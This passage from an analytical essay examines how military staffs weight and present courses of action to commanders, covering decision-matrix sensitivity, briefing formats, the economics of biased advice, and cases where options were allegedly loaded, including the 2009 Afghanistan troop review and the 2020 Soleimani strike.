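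Kibler and colleagues also added an algorithm to the program that finds the smallest combined change in weights that would bring another option level with the leader. In one sample printout, the leading option scored 79 and the runner-up 51. The scores would be equal only if, among other changes, the weight on own forces fell from about 50 per cent to 3 per cent and the weight on enemy forces more than doubled. A commander who saw this could stop arguing about whether the weight on own forces should be 45 or 55 per cent. In the river example, by contrast, a small change in the weights would be enough to make the scores equal.

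The researchers tried the aid on five officers, who each worked through the same exercise twice, and then on eleven more at Fort Leavenworth. The first group needed about an hour the first time and 35 minutes the second. Their weights varied between attempts, but never enough to change the order of the options. Officers in both groups had trouble weighting the differences between the options and tended to weight each factor by its general importance instead, although practice and instruction largely corrected this in the second group. Most liked the aid, and one found it tedious. These results suggest that the aid gave fairly stable answers, but officers can repeat a bad judgment, and the trials didn't test whether the chosen plans were good.

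Kibler and colleagues also assumed that every option was a serious contender. They said a staff with a lead candidate and "weak alternatives thrown in" would hardly need help deciding. That is true, but such a staff could still use the printout to impress its commander.

### Letting the commander set the weights

Another approach is to get the weights directly from the commander. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, tested this with the Finnish Air Force. Two commanders of air operations each described their intent for two simulated defensive battles, then weighted three criteria: keeping their own aircraft alive, destroying enemy aircraft and saving missiles. Each commander did the weighting by five different methods. These are the weights that one of them, Commander B, gave for the first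 battle:

| Method | How the commander sets the weights | Own survival | Saving missiles | Enemy losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMARTER | Ranks the criteria, and a fixed formula supplies the weights | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Direct | States the weights outright | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Swing | Compares the gain from the worst to the best result on each criterion | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| SMART | Rates each criterion against a reference criterion | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
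| AHP | Compares the criteria in pairs | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The order of importance was the same every time, but the weight on survival ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. That difference can decide a close contest. Suppose a staff ranks two options, and one is better on survival but worse on the other two criteria. That option would lose with the Swing weights, tie with the Direct weights and win with the other three. So the staff officer who chooses the weighting method can affect the result even when the commander sets the weights.

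In the trial, the method made little difference. Virtanen and colleagues generated 2,041 possible courses of action by combining different missile ranges, decision ranges and distances between flights. For the second battle, all five sets of Commander B's weights produced the same best option and the same top five. But these five options were very similar. In the best one, all four flights fired at long range, and in each of the others one flight fired at medium range. The choice between *North* and *South* is much more sensitive to the weights.

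The commanders preferred the Direct and Swing methods. They found AHP impractical and SMARTER the easiest, though they knew that SMARTER gave the staff less information. The researchers suspected that Commander B had misapplied SMART and AHP, which may explain part of the spread.

Next, one group of staff officers planned each battle from the commander's written intent alone, while different officers also used the weights. In simulations, the plans made with the weights matched the commanders' intentions better. This is encouraging because the commander's priorities reached officers two levels down without several people rewording them. But the trial was very small, and some of the difference may have come from the officers rather than the weights.

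Commanders could set the weights, but other people determined the scores. Five air warfare experts devised rules that ranked all 2,041 options on each criterion, and the researchers converted the ranks into points. The researchers admit that this scoring is open to challenge. Because the points depend on rank, the same weights could also give a different answer if the set of options changed.

### Better formulas

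*Enhancing the military decision making process with a simple multi-attribute scoring heuristic* (Nunn, 2010) proposes improving the calculation with SMASH-D, a method that scores options with distance functions. A distance function generally measures how far an option falls from a reference point, such as an imaginary plan that is best on everything. This can preserve the size of the differences between options, which ranking discards. Nunn combined the method with sensitivity analysis and argued that this gives commanders a better tool. However, distance scoring still has the *Ferry* problem if the scale depends on the options, and someone still has to set the weights.

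Radovanović, Živković and Crnogorac (2025), from Serbia, wanted to make choosing a brigade's course of action less subjective. They derived weights from comparisons between ranked criteria and used a method called EDAS to score each option by its distance from the average option. Adding or removing an option changes the average, so a throwaway option can affect these scores too.

Kiratsoudis and Tsiantos, in *Strategic modeling innovations*, used entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. In the usual form of entropy weighting, a criterion gets more weight when the options differ more on it, and none when the options all score the same. One advantage is that no officer can simply pick the weights. Kiratsoudis and Tsiantos report that a case study and a sensitivity analysis validated their model.

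Weights based only on the spread of the scores can be very strange for a choice between military plans, though. Suppose *North* would result in 400 casualties and use 10 truckloads of fuel, while *South* would result in 200 casualties and use 40 truckloads. The standard entropy formula gives fuel about 77 per cent of the weight and casualties about 23 per cent, because the fuel figures differ by a larger ratio. Few generals would knowingly accept that trade. A staff could also increase the weight on fuel by adding an option that uses an absurd amount of it. The division would then act on a judgment about lives and fuel that the formula has made harder to see.

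### The matrix as a record of judgment

Many officers would say that all this takes the matrix too seriously. They see it as a way to record and explain a judgment the staff has already formed after a day and a night of thinking about the options. If the totals contradict that judgment, they think the staff is right to change the weights, just as someone would correct a summary that doesn't match the report. Davis notes that Army doctrine left the final decision to the commander's experience, skill and judgment, and Schropfer warns commanders and staffs not to rely on the matrix alone, because its inputs are largely subjective.

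Kibler and colleagues pointed out that all decisions involve subjective judgment, and that a table of scores at least shows where people disagree. A general who hears only that the staff prefers *North* has little to question, but if he can see that they ranked it first for simplicity, he can ask why they consider a night attack on the strongest defences simple.

But the staff may present the matrix as something more. The Center for Army Lessons Learned calls the comparison of courses of action "an objective process", although it treats the decision matrix as only one common technique for it. A general who has read this and then sees 8 against 9 on a slide may reasonably think that the staff calculated the answer. If the staff actually chose *South* first and adjusted the table afterwards, the totals are evidence only that the staff likes *South*, which he already knew from the recommendation.

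The defence works best when the staff tells the general how fragile the totals are. The staff can show him the weights before the wargame and put the smallest change that would reverse the result next to the final totals. Here they would note that *South* wins by one point, but loses by one point if someone takes *Ferry* off the slide.

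## The decision briefing and the staff recommendation

The general of the river division sits down at ten o'clock on Tuesday morning for the decision briefing, where he will hear which crossing his staff prefers. After the staff's 22 hours of work on the problem, he has perhaps half an hour to take in the result before the brigades need an answer.

### The order of the briefing

*ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), the US Army's guide for staff officers, lists the steps of the briefing in order. The staff starts with significant changes in the intelligence picture, the facts and the assumptions. It reviews the approved mission and the intents of the commander and his superior, then describes the enemy courses of action it planned against. Next it presents the friendly options one at a time, with the assumptions, outline, wargame results and changes for each. After presenting them all, it shows how they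 did on the evaluation criteria, compares them and recommends one. The briefing ends with the commander's decision.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned starts the briefing with the intents of the two headquarters above and the condition of the force, but also puts the recommendation at the end. This lets the commander form an opinion before he hears the staff's, though he may already have one. Nearly all the teams in the experiment by Fallesen and colleagues reached a conclusion early, and the commander has probably seen these options once already, before the wargame.

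In the river division, the intelligence officer describes the enemy and the operations officer presents the crossings. The chief of staff (in a smaller unit, the executive officer) points out what the wargame changed in each option. If the staff can't agree on a recommendation, the chief of staff picks one, often after acting as the neutral controller of the wargame.

The Army wants the staff to discuss any significant disagreement with the commander. That could matter a great deal to a supply officer who thinks the roads to the bend will collapse under the traffic. But the staff judges which disagreements are significant, and the chief of staff may think they settled this one at three in the morning.

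The Army also tells staffs to remind the commander how they defined each criterion and to show him the raw results beside the scores. A commander who sees "200 casualties" next to a score of 1 can do some of the weighing himself.

### What it costs to say no

If the general approves the recommended option or another the staff presented, the staff sends the brigades a warning order and starts writing the full order. If he changes an option or supplies his own, the staff has to analyse the new version and present the results with a new recommendation. The same presumably applies if he combines two options, for example by crossing at the bend while a smaller force feints at the highway, because nobody has wargamed that combination. If he rejects every option, the staff goes back to developing options.

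Further staff work uses up some of the 44 hours the brigades have left, so switching to a different plan makes sense only if the general thinks it is enough of an improvement to justify the delay.

Even among the options on the slides, some can be harder to choose than others. After deciding, the commander issues final planning guidance, which includes the risk he is willing to accept. He needs his own superior's approval for any risk that might wreck the superior's mission. Because *South* leaves so little margin before the deadline, the general probably has to call the corps commander before choosing it, though he may not have to for *North*.

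Once the fighting starts, staffs often shorten the briefing. Harrell describes a "plans update brief" in which a division's planners present their mission analysis, get a course of action approved and receive the general's guidance in one meeting. He thinks they can also use it to hand the plan to the team that will refine it, in about fifteen minutes. The general may be giving guidance on a plan that already exists.

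### Completed staff work

Many officers learn that a good recommendation leaves the superior with nothing to do but sign. They call this completed staff work, after Colonel Archer Lerch's *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* (1942), a memorandum drafted for the Provost Marshal General, the head of the US Army's military police. The *Army and Navy Journal* published it in January 1942. Its origin is not quite certain. A blog post, *Completed Staff Work* (2018), mentions a rival attribution to Brigadier G.E.R. Smith of the Canadian Army, who released the text in 1943. If the journal's date is right, the text already existed by then.

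Lerch wanted a staff officer to study a problem and present a solution so complete that the chief need only approve or disapprove it. The officer works out the details and may consult other staff officers about them, but should not consult the chief, however perplexing they are. "He needs answers, not questions," Lerch wrote. The officer keeps rewriting until only the best of the actions considered is left, and usually submits it as a single document for signature, without comment. As a final test, the officer asks whether, if he were the chief, he would sign it and stake his professional reputation on it.

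Lerch thought this would protect the chief from half-baked ideas and long memoranda. He candidly added that it would also help a staff officer with "a real idea to sell". A format that saves the chief's time will also help an officer get his way.

The decision briefing is in tension with Lerch's approach, because the river division's general sees several proposals while Lerch's chief sees one. Lerch was also writing for an office that made policy and sent out documents, where a chief who refused to sign a letter lost an afternoon. A general who rejects a plan may lose the time his brigades need to carry it out.

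A more serious problem is that Lerch's memorandum doesn't distinguish between details the staff can work out and judgements that only the commander has the authority to make. An officer who follows it strictly will treat the acceptable number of casualties as another detail for the staff to work out. Lerch could fairly reply that he was trying to stop officers from handing their own work back to the commander, and that a general with several hundred staff can't answer everyone's questions.

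In practice, a staff can fall between the two ideals. If Rector is right that the alternatives are often barely developed, the general may have one option ready to sign and two that need more work.

### What a recommendation can tell the commander

The general could avoid some of this pressure by telling the staff to leave the recommendation off the slides, but he would lose information. The staff's preference summarizes things it learned overnight that don't fit in a table. How much he can learn from that preference depends on how closely the staff's aims match his.

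The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much an adviser can communicate when the adviser loses nothing by giving advice and the decision-maker can't check it. In their standard example, the adviser knows the state of the world, s, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The decision-maker chooses an action, a, without knowing s. The decision-maker's loss is (a − s)², so the best action for them is s itself. The adviser's loss is (a − s − b)², so the adviser always wants an action that is higher by b, the bias. Both know b.

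Suppose the general must decide how long to shell the far bank before the crossing, on a scale from 0 (no shelling) to 1 (ten hours). The staff has worked out the length that would suit him best. Because the staff is a little more cautious than he is, it always prefers half an hour more than that, a bias of 0.05.

If the general believed an exact figure, the staff would add half an hour to it. He would learn to subtract half an hour, and the staff would then add more. The general therefore can't rely on exact figures, but he can still learn something from rough categories such as "short", "medium" and "long". He can respond to each word with the middle of the range it covers. To exaggerate, the staff would have to move up a whole category, which usually overshoots what the staff wants.

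For this to work, the staff must be indifferent between two neighbouring words when the truth lies exactly on the border between them. A little algebra shows that each range must then be longer than the one below it by 4b, or two hours in this case. With N ranges, these increases add up to 2N(N − 1)b. The total has to be below 1, or there would be no room for the first range. With a bias of 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the staff can send at most three distinct messages:

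| What the staff says | Best length for the general | What the general orders |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 to 1 h 20 min | 40 min |
| Medium | 1 h 20 min to 4 h 40 min | 3 h |
| Long | 4 h 40 min to 10 h | 7 h 20 min |

At the first border, the best length is 1 hour 20 minutes, but the staff would like 1 hour 50 minutes. That is 70 minutes from both 40 minutes and 3 hours, so the staff has no reason to prefer either word.

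With half an hour of bias, the general receives one of three words instead of a precise figure. The advice still helps, because it cuts the general's typical (root-mean-square) error from nearly three hours to about an hour and a quarter. With a bias of two and a half hours, a quarter of the scale, not even two messages would work, and the general would learn nothing.

The general in this model knows which way the staff is biased and allows for it, so both sides lose precision but his average decision does not move in the staff's favour. A real staff can steer a general who misjudges its bias. If he thinks the staff is neutral, he will accept its figure with the extra half hour included. A real staff also writes the options, unlike the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model.

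In other ways, a real briefing is easier for the general than the one in the model. He can check some claims, for instance by asking for the ammunition tables, and the staff has a reason not to mislead him because it will have to brief him again. He can also listen to officers with different biases. The supply officer, who has to truck the shells forward, may want less shelling than the general does. The supply officer's agreement that the shelling should be long is therefore stronger evidence than the artillery officer's would be.

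### How people respond to advice and defaults

Most experiments on advice ask people to estimate something, show them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. Researchers measure how far people move towards the advice. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022), Bailey and colleagues pooled many such studies and found that people moved about 39 per cent of the way on average, with large differences between studies. If the general thought three hours of shelling was right and the staff recommended five, a shift of that size would take him to about three hours and 47 minutes.

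These studies suggest that people tend to hold on to their own judgements, sometimes more than they should. But the participants had made an estimate before they saw the advice. The studies can't show how far a general would follow the staff's recommendation if he had been too busy to form a view of his own.

A recommendation also works somewhat like a default, the option that takes effect unless someone chooses otherwise. The resemblance isn't exact, because the general must still give an order, but the recommended plan is the easiest one to order. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Roughly, an option that half of people would otherwise choose would attract about three-quarters of them as the default. The effect varied widely. It was stronger when people took the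 default as a sign of what its designer thought they should do, and a staff recommendation is explicitly such a sign.

The true average may be much smaller. Journals prefer striking results, so published effects tend to be too large. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a larger set of studies covering defaults and many other nudges, or small changes in how a choice is presented. Their correction reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. They allowed that some nudges might still work. Defaults are among the more plausible candidates, but 0.68 is probably too high for defaults in general.

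Most of these studies involved ordinary people making everyday choices, and good experiments that change only the recommendation put before a real commander are hard to find. The nearest useful evidence comes from politicians, who count as commanders here when they choose among military options. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians stuck with a policy described as the status quo more often than ordinary citizens did. Their experience of making decisions evidently didn't protect them from this tendency, although a status quo is not the same as a recommendation.

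The effect may be weaker on a trained commander, because he knows the subject, will answer for the result, and has been taught that he may reject the plan. But saying no is harder for him than for someone who only has to tick a different box on a form, and he has less time to think about it. The most reasonable guess is that a recommendation seldom turns a commander against a plan he strongly favours, but often decides the matter when he is torn or hasn't had time to form a view.

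### Whose estimate is it?

Milan Vego, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, argues in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process* (2018) that the process discourages commanders from forming their own view before the briefing. He says the services have absorbed the commander's estimate of the situation into staff planning, and the staff now prepares a briefing for almost every step of what used to be the commander's own reasoning. In his view, a commander who took full part in that reasoning would not need any of these briefings, and the ideal number for a tactical commander is zero.

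Much of Vego's evidence comes from the manuals. The commander's intent is fifteenth among the Army's 18 mission analysis tasks, which he calls "almost an afterthought". He also complains that each course of action now contains so many boundaries, control measures and command posts that it amounts to a small plan, which makes it hard to see which option is more likely to succeed. The Army's estimate formats of 1932 and 1984 both ended with "decision", and he objects that the current process calls the commander's choice "COA approval", a name that would suit Lerch's chief, who only approves or disapproves.

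Vego wants to separate the estimate from planning and give it back to the commander, who would ideally write it alone with input from the staff. Each option would state only who does what and where, leaving timings and methods until after the decision. The commander would test every friendly option against every enemy option, keep those that succeed most often, and choose a best and a second-best. He would then take both options to his own superior, who would still receive a short list with a recommendation and could approve, change or reject the options.

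Vego shows convincingly that the manuals have grown, but their contents are weak evidence of how much commanders do. He also says little about how a division commander would find the time. Harrell describes a division that controls one fight while planning the next two, and a general who wrote every estimate himself would have little time left to command.

Defenders of the process can reply that the commander keeps control by giving early guidance and approving the criteria. On this view, the staff use the briefing to report how the options did against his criteria, so their recommendation mostly follows from his priorities. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023), an analyst at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, calls the process proven but says that it "requires commander involvement and staff mastery to make it effective".

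This reply is close to Vego's view of what matters, but differs on whether the present process can secure it. The reply is strongest when the general writes the guidance himself and sets the weights as well as approving the criteria. It is weaker when he approves criteria the staff recommended, because he is responding to a staff proposal on Monday evening much as he will on Tuesday morning.

The general can get part of what Vego wants without changing any manual. Before the briefing, he can spend ten minutes writing down which crossing he would choose and what would change his mind. If he chose *North* and the staff recommends *South*, he can ask what the staff has learned that he didn't know. If the staff can say only that *South* scored one point higher, he has a good reason to keep his own choice.

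## Surrounding a preferred option with unattractive ones

The river division's staff added *Ferry* because it wanted three options on its slides. It could do so without thinking the old ferry landing was a good place to cross or wanting to fool the general. But a staff can also add a weak option to make its preferred plan look sensible by comparison. In both cases, the general sees three crossings but has fewer than three real choices.

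### Filling the slots

Army officers write openly about this. Brender found that staffs were used to producing one directed course of action "with two throwaways". In *A Lesson from History*, the US Army strategist Chersicla (2023) says that some planners present throwaways to push the commander towards the option they prefer. Others do so because they think they already know what the commander wants, or run out of time, but still have to show a set number of options.

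Habits earlier in the process make the shortage of time worse. *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (From the Green Notebook, 2018), by an officer who used to observe and coach units in training, describes how the operations officer often starts developing options before the staff has analysed the enemy. The other sections avoid helping with that analysis, and the intelligence officer complains that there is no time left for it. An operations officer who starts this early probably has a favourite plan before anyone knows much about the enemy, and the staff still has to produce other options to present with it.

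Throwaway options often fail the screening criteria, and which ones they fail depends on why the staff included them. The quickest way to fill a slot is to copy an existing plan with small changes, so a filler may not be distinguishable from that plan. It may also be incomplete, because nobody has spent much time on it. An option meant to make another look better is more likely to be unacceptable or infeasible. For the river, the staff might present a daylight assault along the whole front, which would kill more soldiers than any general would accept, or a crossing that needs a third bridge. If the plan were to wait until Friday for that bridge, it would miss the deadline and so be unsuitable.

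The criteria give limited protection because the staff that wants the option on the slide also decides whether it passes. Brender's standard is more demanding. He thinks the division should be able to use the plans it rejects, as branch plans or deception plans. The enemy will believe in a false crossing only if the division could have crossed there. *South* would make a good deception, but the daylight assault would make a poor one because the enemy can also see that the plan is bad.

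### Kissinger's Option Two

*Milley denies ever advocating attack on Iran* (Washington Examiner, 2023) quotes General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telling CNN that the chiefs typically offer the president "course of action, one, two, or three", with the costs, the risks and a recommendation.

In *Crisis and Confrontation* (1979), Kissinger gave the best-known description of how officials abuse this format. He wrote that government departments exist to develop a preferred policy, not a range of choices. If the president forces them to present options, they typically put their own between "two absurd alternatives as straw men". A decision-maker who knew nothing about the subject could therefore satisfy the departments by always choosing "Option Two".

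If that is true, a president given three options learns no more than he would from one recommendation, and the presentation is less honest. Kissinger was not a neutral witness, since he had competed with those departments for influence as Richard Nixon's national security adviser. But he also criticised the opposite arrangement, in which officials agree among themselves and the president can only approve or reject the result. He thought this had happened under Eisenhower. A president who rejects the agreed plan has no other to carry out, so his occasional rebellions don't last.

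Peter Rodman, who held a senior Pentagon post under George W. Bush, also complained that it was hard to get the military to offer anything besides "do nothing and thermonuclear war", according to Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020) in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* The three writers, who had all worked on such decisions in government, call this the Goldilocks format, with one option too mild, one too extreme and one just right. They say the throwaway options typically get much less planning than the preferred one.

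### The Afghanistan review of 2009

General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had given him sixty days to assess the war and say what he needed. McChrystal submitted the assessment in August without a troop number, because he worried that readers would turn straight to the number and ignore the reasoning. A small team worked out the number separately and in secret.

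*Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* (Brand, 2013) describes how McChrystal's planners estimated how many more troops they needed. Brand was the historian of McChrystal's American command and interviewed the planners afterwards. They arrived at about 40,000 using several theories of how many soldiers a counterinsurgency needs, and about 45,000 using estimates from commanders around the country. McChrystal recommended roughly 43,000, though press accounts usually put his request at 40,000.

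McChrystal presented 40,000 troops as the middle of three options. *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (The National Interest, 2013) describes the low option as 10,000 to 11,000 troops, mostly to train Afghan forces, and the high option as 85,000 for a more robust counterinsurgency. *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* (ABC News), which relied on a source familiar with the request, instead describes the low option as no extra troops. The source said McChrystal recommended 40,000 as the minimum for a chance of success. ABC News thought he must have known that the military was too stretched to supply the highest number, which would make that option infeasible as well as unwelcome.

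President Barack Obama held ten meetings on Afghanistan between September and late November. At the eighth, on 11 November, he told his military advisers, "You have given me one option," according to *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward, 2010). Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, protested that they had tried to present a range. In Woodward's account, everyone had acknowledged that two of the four options then under consideration weren't close to feasible, and Obama saw the other two as variations on sending 40,000 more troops. Mullen later explained that he "didn't see any other path".

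Star-Bulletin's *Inside the Situation Room* (2009), an earlier reconstruction of the same meeting, describes Obama as frustrated mainly by the timetable. He held up a chart showing troop numbers rising over 18 months and then slowly falling, and told his advisers to push the curve to the left. The Gazette's *In review of Afghan strategy, Obama held out for faster surge* reports that more than two weeks earlier he had asked for a plan that sent the troops in quickly and fixed a date to start withdrawing them. The accounts are compatible, because a president who had asked for a different kind of plan could easily feel that several slow ones were all the same option.

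On 1 December Obama announced that he was sending 30,000 troops. Most would arrive within six months, and withdrawals would begin after eighteen. He had dictated the terms himself in a six-page document, which suggests that none of the options presented to him was what he wanted. But officials who briefed Bergen, a CNN analyst, and other reporters at the time said that he had picked the option with the fastest deployment.

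The participants also disagreed about whether the military had slanted the options toward the one it preferred. Obama later told aides that military leaders were "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted". White House officials suspected the military of leaking details to pressure him, while military and State Department officials suspected the White House of leaking to undermine the case for more troops. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, called the debate healthy, and General James Jones, the national security adviser, said that nobody ended the review with the opinion they started with.

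Brand's account is good evidence that the planners did not simply make up 43,000 to fit between two other numbers, but it is less convincing as evidence that 43,000 was right. McChrystal and his deputy heavily influenced the second estimate, so its agreement with the first is weaker confirmation than it seems. More importantly, both troop estimates assumed McChrystal's strategy of protecting the population, while the president was still deciding whether he wanted that strategy. A review of Woodward's book *Obama's Wars* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* makes the related complaint that Obama could in effect only choose between two military plans that differed in the number of troops.

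Training, rather than deliberate manipulation, may explain much of this. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes 2016) points out that civilian leaders expect several options quickly, while officers learn to give their best advice after detailed planning. The officers want the president to state his goals first, but he can't sensibly do that until he knows what each option would require. After thirty years of working this way, an officer may sincerely believe that three sizes of the same plan offer the president a range of options.

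On this evidence, the set of options was too narrow, and those at either end were probably never serious contenders. The claim that officers designed the set to corner the president rests mainly on what he and his aides believed. Obama still approved most of the military's request despite his doubts, which Brookings' *An Obama Story Bob Woodward Doesn't Tell* treats as reassuring. He had moved towards a large but temporary buildup as he learned more about the consequences of failure, so ordinary persuasion may explain some of the shift.

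### The Soleimani strike

On the night of 2 January 2020, an American drone killed Major General Qassem Soleimani, the head of Iran's Quds Force, as he left Baghdad airport. Within days, the press reported that the Pentagon had never expected Donald Trump to choose the option of killing him.

*Qassem Soleimani death*, a New York Times report republished by Firstpost, describes the options officials gave Trump after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. They included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities and Iranian-backed militias. The report says the Pentagon "tacked on" the extreme option of killing Soleimani mainly to make the others seem reasonable. Trump first chose to strike a militia. After watching television pictures of protesters storming the US embassy in Baghdad, he chose to kill Soleimani instead, which stunned top Pentagon officials.

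Mark Esper, the defense secretary, denied the central claim. "We didn't put any option on the table that we didn't believe in," he told reporters on 6 January, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon vigorously defends Trump's decision to kill top Iranian general*. CENTCOM's *Press Briefing by Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper* (2020) records him saying the next day that he and his colleagues had supported every option they presented, though he wouldn't say what the others were. Milley's spokeswoman said some of the other sources' characterisations were false but didn't say which.

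Both sides had reasons to misrepresent why the strike was offered. An official alarmed by it might prefer to say that nobody had meant it seriously, and Esper could hardly admit that he had offered the president a killing just to make another option look better. Esper and Milley defended the strike before the Senate in March, as The Washington Times (2020) reported, but their approval afterwards is weak evidence of why the option was on the list.

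The most detailed account by a named participant came four years later from General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the strike as head of US Central Command. In *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran's ruthless general*, an essay adapted from his memoir and reprinted by Middle East Transparent, he writes that he asked about plans to strike Soleimani soon after taking command in March 2019, found them unsatisfying and ordered better ones. By late autumn his planners had developed ways to strike him in both Syria and Iraq.

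After the rocket attack, McKenzie's preferred choice was to hit the militia's supplies and leave Soleimani alone. But he knew that Trump was interested in Soleimani, so he sent Washington a paper on what might follow a strike on him. He did not recommend against the strike. He dates Trump's order to 29 December, before the embassy protests, which he thinks only hardened Washington's desire to act. His account contradicts the Times on when and why Trump made the choice, but he agrees that the order was a surprise and recalls that when he told his staff, "everyone's head snapped back just a little".

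The idea wasn't new to the White House either. NBC News reported that officials had discussed killing Soleimani in 2017, and that Trump had later said he would consider it only if Iran's side attacked Americans. An American had been killed by late December 2019.

By McKenzie's account, the strike plan was feasible and fairly complete, so it's hard to call it a throwaway that nobody had worked on. But officials in Washington could still have included it to make milder options look better, and McKenzie learned what happened at the president's briefing only when Milley telephoned him afterwards. The reported motive is therefore plausible but unproven. It's safer to say that military leaders offered an option they did not prefer and were surprised when Trump chose it.

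Trump's advisers already had reason to doubt that he would find the extreme option unattractive. According to Esper's memoir, when Iran shot down an American drone earlier, Trump approved the option likely to do the most damage, then cancelled it hours later when he learned that it might kill up to 150 people. Iran Times (2022) reports that Esper had not wanted the larger attack.

### When it works and when it fails

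People often favour a middle option, which psychologists call the compromise effect. It should help a staff most when the commander is short of time, doesn't know which option the staff wants and has nobody else to ask. The tactic's successes are hard to count because a president who takes the middle option without complaint leaves no scandal for reporters to investigate. Most of the documented cases are therefore failures.

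Commanders sometimes notice that a staff has surrounded its preferred option with unattractive ones. In early 2009 Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, finished an initial review of Afghanistan policy for Obama and presented it with his own choice in the middle. The National Interest recounts that Woodward wrote that "everyone recognized this for the stunt it was". A president who sees what a staff is doing can ignore the outer options and judge the middle one on its own, but he still has only one serious plan. Obama had to write much of his own plan, but he had months to do it and Pentagon staff producing thousands of pages for him, while the river division's general has half an hour.

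The staff can also misjudge what the commander dislikes. An extreme option makes the middle one look better only if the commander thinks the extreme one is worse. Chersicla gives the example of the Athenian general Nicias, who tried to stop an invasion of Sicily in 415 BC by telling the assembly that it would take an enormous fleet and army. He hoped the cost would put the voters off, but they decided that such a large force would make the expedition safe, and became keener than before. They also made him one of the commanders of the expedition, which ended in disaster and his death.

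Nicias exaggerated the force needed for one plan rather than presenting three, but his mistake was similar to the one that officials reportedly made with Trump. He expected the size of the force to deter the voters, but it encouraged them to go. Chersicla concludes that planners should never present a course of action they aren't willing to carry out. The rule is most useful for options that would work. If the general picks a crossing that needs three bridges and the division has only two, somebody will have to tell him it can't be done, but if he picks one that is possible but reckless, the brigades may be ordered to carry it out.

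Friend and colleagues note that the Goldilocks format relies on decision-makers knowing that the unattractive options aren't serious, which they don't always know. A new president may think that every option on the slide has the military's support. Esper's statements in January 2020 would have encouraged that belief.

### Splitting the difference

A commander who distrusts a set of options may approve fewer troops than it calls for. In February 2009, before McChrystal's request, Obama approved 17,000 of the 30,000 troops that his commanders wanted for Afghanistan. According to White House sources in Global Issues' *US-AFGHANISTAN* (2009), he did so because General David McKiernan, McChrystal's predecessor, couldn't tell him how the troops would be used. Cutting one request for a specific reason like this has different effects from cutting every request by habit, because staffs learn to expect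 habitual cuts.

In an article that The National Interest discusses, the writer Rosa Brooks reports that a former White House official told her officers will ask for 100,000 troops and $100 billion if they need half that and know the White House will halve every number. The inflated request then confirms the White House's suspicion that the military asks for more than it needs.

Doubling requests would do little harm if both sides understood it perfectly, because the president would halve the request and send the 50,000 troops needed. But he can't tell whether a staff that asks for 100,000 needs 50,000 or the full 100,000. If it needs the full number, halving the request sends half the force the mission needs. If he decides that staffs are now tripling their requests and cuts them to a third, the next staff has a reason to triple. The requests grow and become less informative, as the river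 staff's advice on shelling did once the general started subtracting half an hour from it.

The staff may also inflate the middle option. A president who knows that the staff has put its favourite between two extremes can correct for that, but this is harder if he also thinks the favourite is padded. In 2009 Obama approved 30,000 more troops for Afghanistan, three-quarters of the 40,000 that McChrystal had reportedly called a minimum. Unless allies made up the difference, either the minimum was too high, as a White House that suspected padding would believe, or the plan went ahead with too few troops, as officers who had done the calculation honestly would believe.

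It's hard to tell how often any of this happens, since Brooks's main evidence is what officials on each side said about the other. Large requests can also be sincere. Davidson and colleagues explain that a regional commander doesn't see what operations elsewhere need, so he may ask for an unrealistically large force and reasonably think it is his best advice. If the White House assumes he inflated the request and halves it, he has a good reason to exaggerate next time.

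### Choices that really have a middle

Many honest sets of options look like loaded ones. Whenever a plan depends on a quantity, such as troops, days or money, a staff can propose less and more of it. The best amount is often in between, because too little fails and too much uses more resources than the result is worth. If a staff believed 40,000 troops was the right number and wanted to show the president what fewer or more would achieve, it would have produced much the same slide as a staff that wanted to trick him.

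Extreme options can also help a commander who does not intend to choose them. Seeing what 85,000 troops would add helps him judge whether 40,000 is enough for the job or only a compromise. The staff can present such options without misleading him if it says plainly which ones it could carry out and which it would advise against. McKenzie did something like this in December 2019, when he forwarded options in Yemen, the Red Sea and southern Iran and marked them as not recommended.

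The general can therefore infer little about the staff's motives from an option's position on the slide. He will learn more by asking what would have to change for the staff to recommend each of the other options. For *North*, the staff might need to learn that the highway defenders are weaker than expected. For *Ferry*, which is worse than *South* on all five criteria, something would have to make the crossing preferable, such as the enemy moving his reserve to the bend. If nobody can think of such a change, the general is choosing only between *North* and *South*.

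## Why the set of options changes the choice

Officials who put their favourite plan between two bad ones expect the bad ones to affect the decision. But the plan may also win because they left out the option the commander wanted. Suppose a president wants to send 20,000 troops and his advisers offer him only 38,000 or none. He makes no mistake in approving 38,000, because nothing on the list suits him better. But if he approves it because an added option of 85,000 makes it look moderate, his reasoning is probably flawed.

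Agenda control is the power to influence a decision by determining which options are available. It works even on a commander who knows exactly what he wants. The compromise and attraction effects, which researchers have studied mostly in consumer choices, occur only if the chooser's preferences change with the options offered.

### A proposal and a fallback

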